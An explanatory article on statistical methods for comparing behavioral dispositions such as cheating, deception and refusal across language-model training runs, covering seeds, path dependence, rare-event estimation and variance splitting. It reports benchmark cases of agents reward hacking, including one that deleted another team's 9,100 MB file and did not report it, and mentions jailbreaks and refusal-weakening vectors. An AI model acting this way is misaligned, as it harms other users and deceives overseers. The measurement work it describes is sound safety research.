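# Comparing Behavioral Dispositions Across Training Runs: Statistical Design and Measures of Difference

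## What is being compared when two training runs are compared?

A training run starts from a set of numerical weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, until the language model's outputs fit the data or earn the reward that its developers chose. Researchers compare the models from different runs to learn, for instance, whether a new dataset makes deception more common or whether a safety method makes cheating rarer. Training the same model twice can produce two models that behave differently, and one model can answer the same question differently when asked again. A difference between two models may therefore come from how their developers trained them, from chance variation between runs, or from chance variation in the responses that the researchers collected.

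### Recipes, runs and seeds

A recipe is everything that specifies a training procedure except its randomness: the data, the architecture, the objective (what training rewards or penalizes) and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers fix in advance). A run is one execution of a recipe and produces one model. Multiple runs of the same recipe are called replicates.

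A seed is the number that fixes a run's controlled randomness. Computers draw random numbers from a deterministic generator, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, lists what that sequence typically determines: the initial weights, which training examples share a batch, and which units are temporarily dropped during training, a common guard against overfitting. Definitions of a recipe differ on whether it includes the seed. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, include seeds and exclude only the variation that nobody can control. A narrower definition that leaves seeds out is more convenient for studying replicates, because two executions with different seeds then count as two draws from the same recipe.

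Replicates differ partly because many settings of the weights fit the same data about equally well, and the starting point influences which of them training reaches. Data order also matters because each batch updates weights that earlier batches have already changed. When researchers fine-tune one finished base model several times, every replicate begins from nearly the same weights, so the starting point contributes less variation.

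Fixing the seed does not remove all variation. Bethard points to the TensorFlow library, which has a history of giving different results from identical seeds, especially on graphics processors. These chips can add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on timing, and rounding makes the total depend slightly on that order. These small differences can grow over many thousands of steps.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation between runs. The model samples responses at random, a scorer rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. If one run happens to sample a shortcut early that the scorer wrongly rewards, the shortcut appears in more of the later responses and earns more reward. Training does not reinforce the shortcut in a replicate that never samples it.

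### Dispositions

A disposition is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, such as refusing, deceiving or cheating, over a stated range of situations. A model has a distribution of possible responses to any prompt *x*, and p(*x*) is the probability that a response shows the behavior. The average of p(*x*) over the stated range of prompts is the model's true rate, θ, and the list of p(*x*) values is its per-prompt profile. Two models with the same θ can have different profiles. One might cheat on half of all coding tasks and on nothing else, while the other might cheat occasionally on every kind of task. The range of prompts is part of the definition, so a researcher who changes it is measuring a different disposition.

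Accuracy is simpler to compare than a disposition. Each question has a right answer, and developers usually train toward right answers, so all the replicates have a common target. The training objective often does not determine a disposition. For example, a reward for passing software tests does not determine whether a model short of disk space will delete somebody else's files, so two runs can do equally well on the tests but differ in whether they delete the files. Rare responses also matter more when comparing dispositions. A model that deceives its user once in 100 conversations may be unfit for use, whereas a model that answers one question in 100 incorrectly is still very accurate.

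### Three questions that need different designs

When the question is whether two particular trained models differ, their true rates, θ₁ and θ₂, are fixed numbers. Researchers can estimate the difference between these rates as closely as they like by collecting more responses to more prompts, without training any more models.

*Do these two recipes differ on average?* Each recipe has a mean rate μ, the average of θ over all the runs it could produce. The quantity of interest is the difference in μ between the two recipes. This corresponds to the treatment effect, which König and colleagues define as the expected outcome under a changed recipe minus the expected outcome under the original. Estimating the error in this difference requires replicate runs.

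*How widely do runs of one recipe spread?* The target is the between-run variance, which is the variance of θ across replicates, excluding noise from sampling a finite number of responses. Estimating it requires only one recipe but many runs.

A current ranking shows how easily these questions merge. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, as a public record of how released models behave on safety tests. One of its benchmarks covers reward hacking, which means gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. It scores 20 models by the share of attempts in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. (Gray Swan uses "run" to mean a single attempt by a finished model, not a training run.) *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five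 repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 62.8%, the worst result, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are the right kind of numbers for a company choosing between Neon and Astra, because it will deploy one particular set of weights and doesn't need to know how a retrained Neon would have behaved.

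The ranking is much weaker evidence about recipes, because each model on it represents only one run. A second run is unlikely to appear, since König and colleagues observe that developers now make design decisions at a scale where they can train a model only once. The interval that Faisal reports for Claude Opus 5.5, from 1.2% to 7.8%, doesn't account for variation between runs, because every attempt behind it used the same finished model. A gap of 62 points is hard to attribute to an unlucky seed, but the 3.3-point gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 could be due to one. Without replicates, nobody can calculate how much a rerun might change either gap.

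The seven lowest rates all belong to OpenAI and Anthropic models, which suggests that something in those developers' methods matters. But models from one developer may share data, code or even a base model, so the seven models amount to fewer than seven independent observations. Released models also differ in many ways at once. König and colleagues give the example of newer architectures, which arrived together with training data closer to the benchmark tasks, so a comparison of public models cannot easily separate their effects. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat in training, where reward for a passed check can teach them to satisfy the check and skip the work. The explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about training recipes, and testing it would take runs that differ only in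 the reward.

### Path dependence and the limits of seeds

If all the runs of a recipe came out nearly alike, one run would be enough to judge the recipe. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, an essay circulating by September 2022, Hebbar and Hubinger treat the similarity of runs as one part of a wider question about path dependence, which is how strongly the details of training and the course it happens to take affect the finished model's behavior. At the high extreme, the circuits a network learns early (groups of weights that together do some job) vary from run to run and survive to the end, so small accidents at the start become lasting differences. At the low extreme, later training destroys and replaces early circuits, and runs arrive at the same result whatever they learned first.

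Under low path dependence, the findings from auditing one run hold for its recipe, and another lab that follows roughly the same procedure should get roughly the same behavior. However, a check halfway through training is not very informative, because a late reorganization may wipe out whatever the auditors found. Under high path dependence, the halfway check becomes informative, but an audit covers only the run audited, and labs would have to copy each other's procedures very exactly to get the same behavior. Hebbar and Hubinger stay mostly agnostic about which picture is right. They break path dependence into eight properties, suspect that these are correlated, and leave open whether consistency over time trades off against consistency between runs.

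How to summarize replicates depends on how the runs are distributed. Runs may spread along a continuum or fall into a few distinct clusters, as with a hypothetical model that answers five related questions either all "yes" or all "no". If half of a recipe's runs cheat almost always and the other half almost never, the average rate of 50% describes none of them, and an auditor who has only one run cannot tell from it that the other kind exists.

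Real language models seem to fall between the extremes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that runs of one recipe resemble each other more than they resemble runs of other recipes, but are not interchangeable. Researchers usually measure this by changing the seed and training again. A dispute in the comments on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay shows what that method can miss.

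One commenter offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, arguing that training results replicate very well. Another took the bet and described a small network that learns to separate two classes of points. Penalizing large weights for about the first 100 steps makes the network learn a different boundary than it would with ordinary training alone, and that boundary persists for at least 5,000 further steps of ordinary training.

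The same commenter then generalized the argument. Suppose that all but one in 10¹⁵ random starting points lead to the same outcome. A million replicates would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including an exception. But picking out an outcome that rare takes only about 50 bits of selection (2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵), and a simple deliberate change to training can easily supply that much. Runs with different seeds would then show no variance, even though a short extra phase of training could produce a different outcome. The first commenter accepted that this was very probably possible but declined to call it path dependence, because the path would still hardly matter for training as people ordinarily do it.

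Part of the disagreement was over a word, but variance across seeds and sensitivity to small changes in the setup are different properties, and Hebbar and Hubinger list them separately. Training with new seeds is a fair guide to what will happen when a developer reruns exactly the same recipe, but a poor guide to what will happen when another lab reimplements it with its own details or someone tampers briefly with early training. Other comments under the essay suggest that the degree of path dependence varies across machine learning. One commenter predicts low path dependence for a model's overall error and moderate to high path dependence for specific behaviors, which would make benchmark scores a bad proxy for the stability of dispositions. Another expects most safety-relevant path dependence to come from reinforcement learning, where a model's behavior affects its own training data.

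Bethard describes a related limit in ordinary benchmarking, treating the seed as one more hyperparameter. Researchers who compare two architectures by varying only the seed see "a small biased slice of the family" of models that each architecture can produce, because the family also includes models trained with other learning rates, batch sizes and so on. Of the 85 computational linguistics papers Bethard reviewed, 24 made comparisons this way and another 24 used a single fixed seed. Bethard considers it safe to vary the seed to measure how sensitive training is to it, which is the question about spread.

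The argument also applies to dispositions, provided the claim is clear. "This dataset makes models deceptive" is a claim about a family of models, and ten seeds at one learning rate support it only at that learning rate. Varying only the seed is well suited to testing a narrower claim about one exact training recipe. Bethard also advises tuning the seed and keeping the best result, which makes sense when the goal is the highest score. In a study of dispositions, it would hide the spread that researchers are trying to see.

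### Levels of variation

Any measured rate reflects draws at several levels, each nested in or crossed with the others.

| Level | What changes from one draw to the next | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe | Data, architecture, objective or hyperparameters | The same training with and without a penalty for cheating |
| Run | The seed and accidents of hardware | Two replicates, one of which finds a shortcut early |
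| Prompt | The situation that the model faces | A full disk, or a failing software test |
| Response | The words or actions that the model samples | Five attempts at one scenario |
| Judge call | The label that a judge gives to one response | A monitor that flags a transcript once and passes it the next time |

The run level can have more than one layer, because chance can affect both the base model and later training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* covers 25 data recipes, each with three base models and two seeds of later training per base model, so the two sources of variation can be separated. Fine-tuning replicates that all start from one base model provide no information about chance variation between base models.

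A judge's errors can also be mostly in one direction. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses an automated model to label cheating in its evaluations. Its staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may still miss cases, they treat the resulting figures as lower bounds.

The standard error of a measured rate is the typical distance between that rate and the value that endless repetition would give, so it depends on what is repeated. If the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is a conventional 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points when only the test is repeated, on the same model. Repeating the training as well could increase the standard error but not reduce it.

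The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one independent observation. Suppose researchers train one model from each of two recipes, collect 1,000 independent responses from each model, and find cheating rates of 8% and 12%. With the response as the unit, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. The 4-point gap is three times as large, so these two models almost certainly differ. But suppose the true cheating rate also varies between runs of the same recipe, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two such runs would then have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and a 4-point gap would not be unusual. When comparing recipes, the unit is the run, so the researchers have one observation of each recipe however many responses they collect.

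Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, so a test with 80% power misses it one time in five. Collecting more responses raises the power to tell two models apart. It also raises the power to tell two recipes apart, but only until sampling noise is small compared with the spread between runs. After that, researchers have to train more models to raise the power further.

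## How many responses does it take to measure a rare behavior in one model?

The most common measure of a disposition is a rate on an evaluation suite. Researchers give the model a fixed list of prompts, label each response as showing the behavior or not, and report the share that do. This rate depends on which prompts are in the suite. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions but 6% on a battery of 48. For one finished model and a judge that labels correctly, the remaining error comes from random variation in which prompts and responses are sampled.

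### The error in a measured rate

If each of *n* responses independently shows the behavior with probability *p*, the standard error of the measured rate is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For a 1% rate and 1,000 responses, that is 0.31 percentage points, or nearly a third of the rate. When *p* is small, the standard error as a fraction of the rate is about 1/√(*np*), where *np* is the expected number of responses that show the behavior. This relative error is about 32% with 10 such responses and about 10% with 100, however many responses were sampled in total.

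The usual 95% interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It assumes that measured rates follow a normal curve around the true rate, which fails when the true rate is near zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that a sample with no events has an estimated standard error of zero, so the interval has no width. If the true rate is 1% and researchers collect 100 responses, they will see no events 37% of the time, and the "95%" interval will contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

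Three other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It excludes a candidate rate only if that rate would produce a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, less than 2.5% of the time. A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it on the data. With a uniform prior and *k* events in *n* responses, the updated distribution is Beta(1+*k*, 1+*n*−*k*), and the interval is its middle 95%.

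For two events in 200 responses, the four methods give:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal | −0.38% to 2.38% |
| Wilson | 0.27% to 3.57% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.12% to 3.57% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.31% to 3.55% |

The normal interval includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit, which is the one that matters for safety, is more than a percentage point too low. The Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

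### Zero events and the rule of three

Safety evaluations often find no instances of the behavior they test for. If *n* responses contain none, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate *p* is about 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. The probability of no events in *n* responses is (1−*p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1−*p*) ≈ −3, and ln(1−*p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The upper end of a two-sided 95% exact interval is about 3.7/*n*.

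Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to published safety benchmarks. Even if a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the result only shows that its compliance rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that complies with one such request in 1,000 would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

The same equation gives the number of responses needed to see a behavior at least once. For a 1% behavior and a 95% chance of seeing it, the answer is 299. Telling two models apart takes many more. At the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, each model needs about

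*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1−*p*₁) + *p*₂(1−*p*₂)] / (*p*₁−*p*₂)²

responses, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two true rates.

| True rate | Responses to see it once (95% probability) | Responses per model to tell it from double the rate (80% power) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 200 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 23,500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 235,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the rate requires ten times as many responses. Halving a 1% rate is harder to detect than doubling it, because there are fewer events to count. Kaur gives 4,670 responses per model as the number needed to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power to detect that difference is only about 23%.

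### Repeated answers to one prompt

All these counts assume independent responses. Researchers often reach them by sampling each prompt several times, but answers to the same prompt resemble each other. A request that gets past a model's refusals once will probably do so again.

The intraclass correlation *r* measures this resemblance. For a yes-or-no behavior, it is the variance of the per-prompt probabilities p(*x*) divided by θ(1−θ), the total variance of a single response. If a model's average rate is 1% because every prompt has a 1% chance of triggering the behavior, *r* is 0 and repeated answers to a prompt are as informative as answers to new prompts. If the average is 1% because one prompt in 100 triggers the behavior every time and the others never do, *r* is 1 and repeated answers add no information.

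With *m* responses per prompt, the variance of the measured rate is 1+(*m*−1)*r* times what it would be with independent responses, where *r* is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. This factor is called the design effect. For *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.3 it is 6.7, so 2,000 responses to 100 prompts give about as much information as 300 independent ones. At a 1% rate, the standard error is 0.57 points, compared with 0.22 for 2,000 independent responses. Sampling more responses per prompt barely helps, because 100 prompts with *r* = 0.3 can never give more information than 100/0.3, or about 333, independent responses.

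Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how prompts and responses get confused as units of measurement. As Kaur recounts, the evaluators sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts that produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. For one of the four, about half the samples were harmful in this way. These results support a per-prompt rate between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the per-response rate can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the total number of harmful responses.

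Prompts can also resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating each passage, rather than each question, as the independent unit tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Safety suites have the same problem when their prompts come from a few templates. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asks each question in six wordings and counts all six as one independent unit.

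The design effect corrects a variance, so dividing *n* by it and then applying the rule of three gives only a rough upper bound. When events are few, Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the probability vary between prompts. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, a Bayesian version of that model was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage for small sets of clustered questions.

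### More prompts or more samples?

New prompts are always at least as informative as repeats, so repeats make sense only because they are cheaper. In Miller's example, p(*x*) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *r* one third. A second answer to each question then cuts the variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation by Žatuchin that shows even smaller returns. Going from one repeat to 20 raised a coefficient of measurement reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

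If a new prompt costs *c* times as much as one more response, the variance for a given budget is lowest at about *m* = √(*c*(1−*r*)/*r*) responses per prompt. For *r* = 0.3 and *c* = 50, *m* is about 11. If new prompts cost almost nothing, one response per prompt is best.

Repeating the same prompts is enough, however, when the suite covers everything of interest, as when a company has 40 fixed workflows and wants the rate on exactly those. Variation between prompts then adds no error, because the company wants the average over those 40 prompts, and enough repeats will bring the estimate as close to the true rate as the company likes.

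Comparing two models on the same prompts also reduces the number of responses needed. Some prompts tend to elicit the behavior from both models, and taking the difference prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. If the two models' scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

Suppose two models each answer the same 1,000 prompts once. The first misbehaves on 30 and the second on 15, with 12 prompts in common. If we treat the responses as separate samples, the difference of 1.5 percentage points has a standard error of 0.66 points. If we pair them by prompt, the standard error falls to 0.46 points. McNemar's test uses only the 21 prompts on which the models differ, where the first model misbehaves on 18 and the second on 3. If each model were equally likely to be the one that misbehaved, a split at least this uneven would occur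 about once in 700 times. Pairing reduces the standard error less when the models misbehave on few of the same prompts, as happens when the behavior is rare and about equally likely on any prompt.

### What an average rate hides

An average can hide differences that per-prompt profiles would reveal. Kaplan found in a preliminary test that fine-tuning on harmful advice left the overall score across seven kinds of misalignment unchanged, although self-interest and acceptance of oversight clearly shifted. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals across eight languages in 22 models. Individual models refused much more in some languages than in others, but those languages differed from model to model, so the effects largely cancelled out when averaged across models.

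The most detailed example measures accuracy rather than a disposition. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared successive versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each. It used the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to distinguish real improvement in patients from fluctuation in their scores. The index divides the change in an item's score by the standard error of that change, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable.

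Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but while it reliably improved on 306 questions, it reliably fell on 254. The median change among these questions was 0.9, or nine answers out of ten. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points. The paper gives two incompatible totals for Llama's changed questions, 426 and 591, but gains and losses are similar in size in both. Losses were also concentrated by subject, with Llama getting worse at physics and Qwen at law, while both improved in the other three subjects.

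One weakness of the method is that Cacioli uses the same standard error for every question, though sampling noise is largest for questions that a model gets right about half the time. At his threshold for Llama, a question with an unchanged 50% success rate would count as "reliably changed" about half the time. He also compares the counts with those from shuffling the version labels, and Qwen's 254 losses did not exceed the chance level of 299. But that level is close to half of Qwen's 560 changed questions, as it would be if shuffling only reversed the direction of changes, so this test is weak evidence on whether the changes are real. The size of the changes is better evidence, because the standard error of a difference is at most 0.22 with ten answers per version, and sampling noise that small cannot explain a typical shift of 0.9. The cancellation is therefore convincing for Qwen but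 less certain for Llama.

Estimating a behavior's probability on each prompt takes more responses than estimating its average across prompts. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and that three responses raised this to 95%. But a majority label only shows whether the behavior's probability on a prompt is above or below 50%. Measuring a 1% probability takes hundreds of responses to the same prompt.

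Noise also makes identical profiles look different. If two identical models each have a 50% rate on every prompt and researchers sample ten responses per prompt, the average gap between their measured rates will be about 18 percentage points. This gap is the noise floor, the difference measured between models that don't actually differ. Researchers can estimate it by sampling one model twice and comparing the two sets of responses, as Kaplan does.

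### Points, ratios and odds

A change from 0.1% to 0.2% is a rise of 0.1 percentage points and also a doubling. The difference in points shows the practical consequence, which here is 1,000 more events per million conversations. But it makes any change in a rare behavior look negligible next to a change from 50% to 55%. The ratio is often more informative about what training did, but it has a ceiling at high rates, since a 60% rate cannot double.

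Odds, *p*/(1−*p*), have no upper limit. For rare behaviors, the odds ratio nearly equals the ratio of rates (it is 2.02 when the rates are 1% and 2%), and taking the logarithm of the odds makes effects at different starting rates easier to compare. But ratios based on few events are very uncertain. If one model shows the behavior in 10 of 1,000 responses and another in 20 of 1,000, the ratio is 2, with a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 4.3. If one model has no events, the ratio is zero or undefined. Reporting the raw counts beside any ratio lets readers see how few events it is based on.

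Odds ratios also depend on how analysts compute them. In Martorell and colleagues' data, models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 14.5% of requests to take power away from someone. Those averages imply an odds ratio of about 5.3. The paper reports 12.7 because its regression gives each prompt and each model its own baseline and estimates the effect for a typical prompt and model. Both numbers are valid, but odds ratios from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same method.

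### Rates too low to observe

A behavior that appears once in a million responses will almost never show up in an evaluation, but a popular model may produce it every day. Several methods can estimate such low rates without sampling responses until the behavior appears.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the prompts most likely to produce the behavior. They estimate that probability, p(*x*), for each evaluation prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p(*x*)). Extreme value theory suggests that, for high enough scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly with ψ. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to a share of 1/*n* to predict the highest probability among *n* future prompts.

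The forecast assumes that the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, that the tail has this shape, and that the evaluation set is large enough to reach the tail. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions, the forecast fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and was too low 34% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast behavior on 90,000, the forecast fell within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Most of these tests tracked the probability of one specific harmful sentence, and none went beyond a thousandfold extrapolation. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that estimates of a tail's shape can mislead, and proposes first checking that the fit is good and stays stable when the cutoff for the tail moves.

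An error of a factor of ten is acceptable when deciding whether a risk deserves attention before release, but it is far too large for telling whether one model's rate is double another's.

Importance sampling can be more precise. Researchers sample from an altered model *q* that misbehaves often, then weight each bad response *y* by *p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A response that is 50 times likelier under the altered model counts as 1/50 of a bad response. The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original rate, as long as *q* can produce every bad response that *p* can.

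Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the altered model by adding a refusal-weakening vector to the original's internal activations. Their estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough for rates near 1 in 10,000. But the reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which would contain only about one event at that rate. The paper also reports a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request, which is far too low for the tests to check. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³. Because wording can matter this much, researchers need many prompts to measure a disposition, even if their estimate for each prompt is perfect.

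The method requires access to the model's weights, and it can give a wrong estimate without warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that this can happen if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original does produce. Most samples miss that kind of failure, and the few that include it are weighted very heavily, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

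In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model rather than building an altered one. They repeatedly shift effort toward partial responses that seem likely to lead to the rare event, keeping track of each response's statistical weight. Their method still relies on the model's internal activations to identify those responses.

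Tests at still lower rates have used much simpler behaviors. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often random inputs make a tiny model choose one particular token (a word or part of a word), with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and gave each estimation method about 65,000 model calls. Importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation from the distribution of the model's internal activations, then direct sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that such extrapolation mainly overestimates rare probabilities.

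*PosteriorBench* (2026) provides large-scale reference data that is closer to ordinary use, with 50 million responses from a small Qwen model to each of 20 real user prompts. It still targets behaviors that a text search can detect, such as profanity or a stray Chinese character. Deception and cheating have no comparable reference data. Comparing two models adds a difficulty because each needs its own altered version. If one version misses a kind of failure that the other finds, the resulting gap will look like a difference in disposition.

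## How can sampling noise be separated from differences between runs?

Two replicates of one recipe will rarely give the same measured rate on a test, even if their true rates are identical, because each rate comes from a finite number of responses. The measured spread across replicates therefore overstates how much the runs differ. To find the real spread, researchers calculate how much spread sampling noise would produce and subtract that from the measured spread.

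### Splitting the variance

Run *j* has a true rate θⱼ and a measured rate θⱼ + *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ is the sampling error. The error averages zero for every run, whatever that run's true rate, so the two parts are uncorrelated and their variances add:

variance of measured rates = between-run variance + average sampling variance

If each run gives *n* independent responses, the sampling variance of run *j* is θⱼ(1−θⱼ)/*n*. Researchers can use this formula to calculate the sampling term, then subtract it from the total variance of the measured rates to get the between-run variance.

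Suppose five runs of one recipe each produce 1,000 responses, and a behavior appears in 12, 31, 18, 45 and 24 of them. The mean count is 26, a rate of 2.6%. The deviations from the mean are −14, 5, −8, 19 and −2, and their squares add up to 650. Dividing by 4, one fewer than the number of runs, gives a variance of 162.5 and a standard deviation of 12.7 responses, or 1.27 percentage points. Binomial noise alone would give a standard deviation of √(0.026 × 0.974/1,000), or 0.50 points.

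| Source | Variance (squared points) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 1.625 | 1.27 |
| Sampling noise | 0.253 | 0.50 |
| Between runs (the difference) | 1.372 | 1.17 |

Overdispersion is variance beyond what the binomial formula predicts. The usual test for it divides the sum of squared deviations by the binomial variance of a single count, and here the result is 650/25.3, or 25.7. If all five runs had the same true rate, this result would follow a chi-square distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 4. A value of 25.7 or higher would then occur about once in 27,000 times, so their true rates almost certainly differ.

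A result that isn't significant is much less informative. With the same number of runs and responses, the test would miss a between-run standard deviation of 0.55 points nearly two-thirds of the time, even though this deviation is slightly larger than the sampling noise.

The intraclass correlation, which is the between-run variance divided by the total variance of a single response, is only about 0.005 in this example. Knowing which run produced a response therefore barely helps predict whether it shows the behavior. Yet 84% of the variance in the measured rates comes from real differences between runs, because averaging 1,000 responses divides the response-level variance by 1,000 but leaves the between-run variance unchanged. With 100 responses per run, sampling noise would be 1.59 points, larger than the real differences.

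If an analyst ignored runs because of the 0.005 figure and treated the data as 5,000 independent responses, the standard error of the recipe's mean rate would be 0.23 points. The standard error calculated from the five run rates is 0.57 points.

The estimate of 1.17 points is rough. If true rates are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the between-run standard deviation is about 0.6 to 3.6 points, and collecting more responses barely narrows it. The same problem arises in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by language models. Its estimates of measurement error have tens of thousands of degrees of freedom, but its estimate of the variance between AI systems has one fewer than the number of systems.

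Subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate when the measured rates happen to be closer together than sampling noise would usually make them. For a single recipe, reporting zero with an upper limit is sensible. An average over many recipes should include the negative values, because replacing them with zeros would bias it upward.

### Models for counts

Subtraction works well when every run has the same number of responses and the behavior is not too rare. When either condition fails, a beta-binomial model is a better fit. It assumes that each run's true rate comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and that the run's count is binomial given that rate. With mean rate μ and intraclass correlation ρ, the variance of a rate measured from *n* responses is μ(1−μ)/*n* × [1+(*n*−1)ρ]. The factor in brackets is the design effect again, with responses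 grouped by run instead of by prompt. A beta-binomial with the mean and variance of the five-run example puts about 90% of the recipe's runs between 1.0% and 4.8%.

Ignoring overdispersion can lead to large errors. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the beta-binomial to coding tests, where the groups are problems and a finished model attempts each one five times. One way to predict the share of problems a model will solve on all five attempts is to raise its overall pass rate to the fifth power, which treats every problem as equally hard. Across 16 models, this prediction was off by about 34 percentage points on average. The beta-binomial was off by 1.0 point when fitted to all five attempts and by 2.3 points when fitted to two.

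A mixed logistic model is more general, because it can include several sources of variation at once:

log-odds of the behavior = overall level + condition + run + prompt + run-by-prompt interaction

The condition has a fixed effect, which experiments are usually designed to estimate. The last three terms are random draws whose variances the model estimates. In the five-run example, the run term would have a standard deviation of just under 0.5, so a run one standard deviation above average has roughly 1.6 times the typical odds of showing the behavior.

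Medical statisticians use the same models to combine small trials. *Laplace approximation, penalized quasi-likelihood, and adaptive Gauss–Hermite quadrature* finds the mixed logistic model especially useful when some trials record no events, but advises at least ten events in total. A study of five runs with three deceptive responses in total is well below that minimum.

All of these models summarize the runs with a single bell-shaped or beta-shaped curve. If the runs fall into two clusters, the fitted variance will be large but won't show them, so the individual rates are worth plotting too.

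Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cautions that averaging reduces only some sources of error. Noise from the choice of items, prompt wording and repetition shrinks as researchers collect more of each. The effect of a fixed choice, such as the temperature or scoring method, stays the same size until researchers vary it.

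### Overall shifts and interactions with prompts

A run might misbehave slightly more than its replicates on every kind of prompt, which is an overall shift. It might instead misbehave more on requests framed as fiction and less on requests framed as research. This interaction between the run and the prompts can leave the average nearly unchanged.

If every run answers the same *N* prompts *m* times each, the variance of the measured rates across runs has three parts. Each prompt's average difficulty across runs isn't one of them, because all the runs answer the same prompts.

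| Source | Contribution to the variance | If the suite is fixed | If the suite is a sample of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shift of the run | σ²(run) | Real difference | Real difference |
| Interaction with prompts | σ²(interaction)/*N* | Real difference | Noise |
| Sampling of responses | σ²(response)/(*Nm*) | Noise | Noise |

A company that tests runs on the 40 fixed workflows it uses should count the interaction between run and prompt as a real difference between runs, since a run that does badly on those workflows will do badly in use. A researcher who uses a sample of prompts to measure deception in general should count it as noise, because another equally good set of prompts would have favored different runs.

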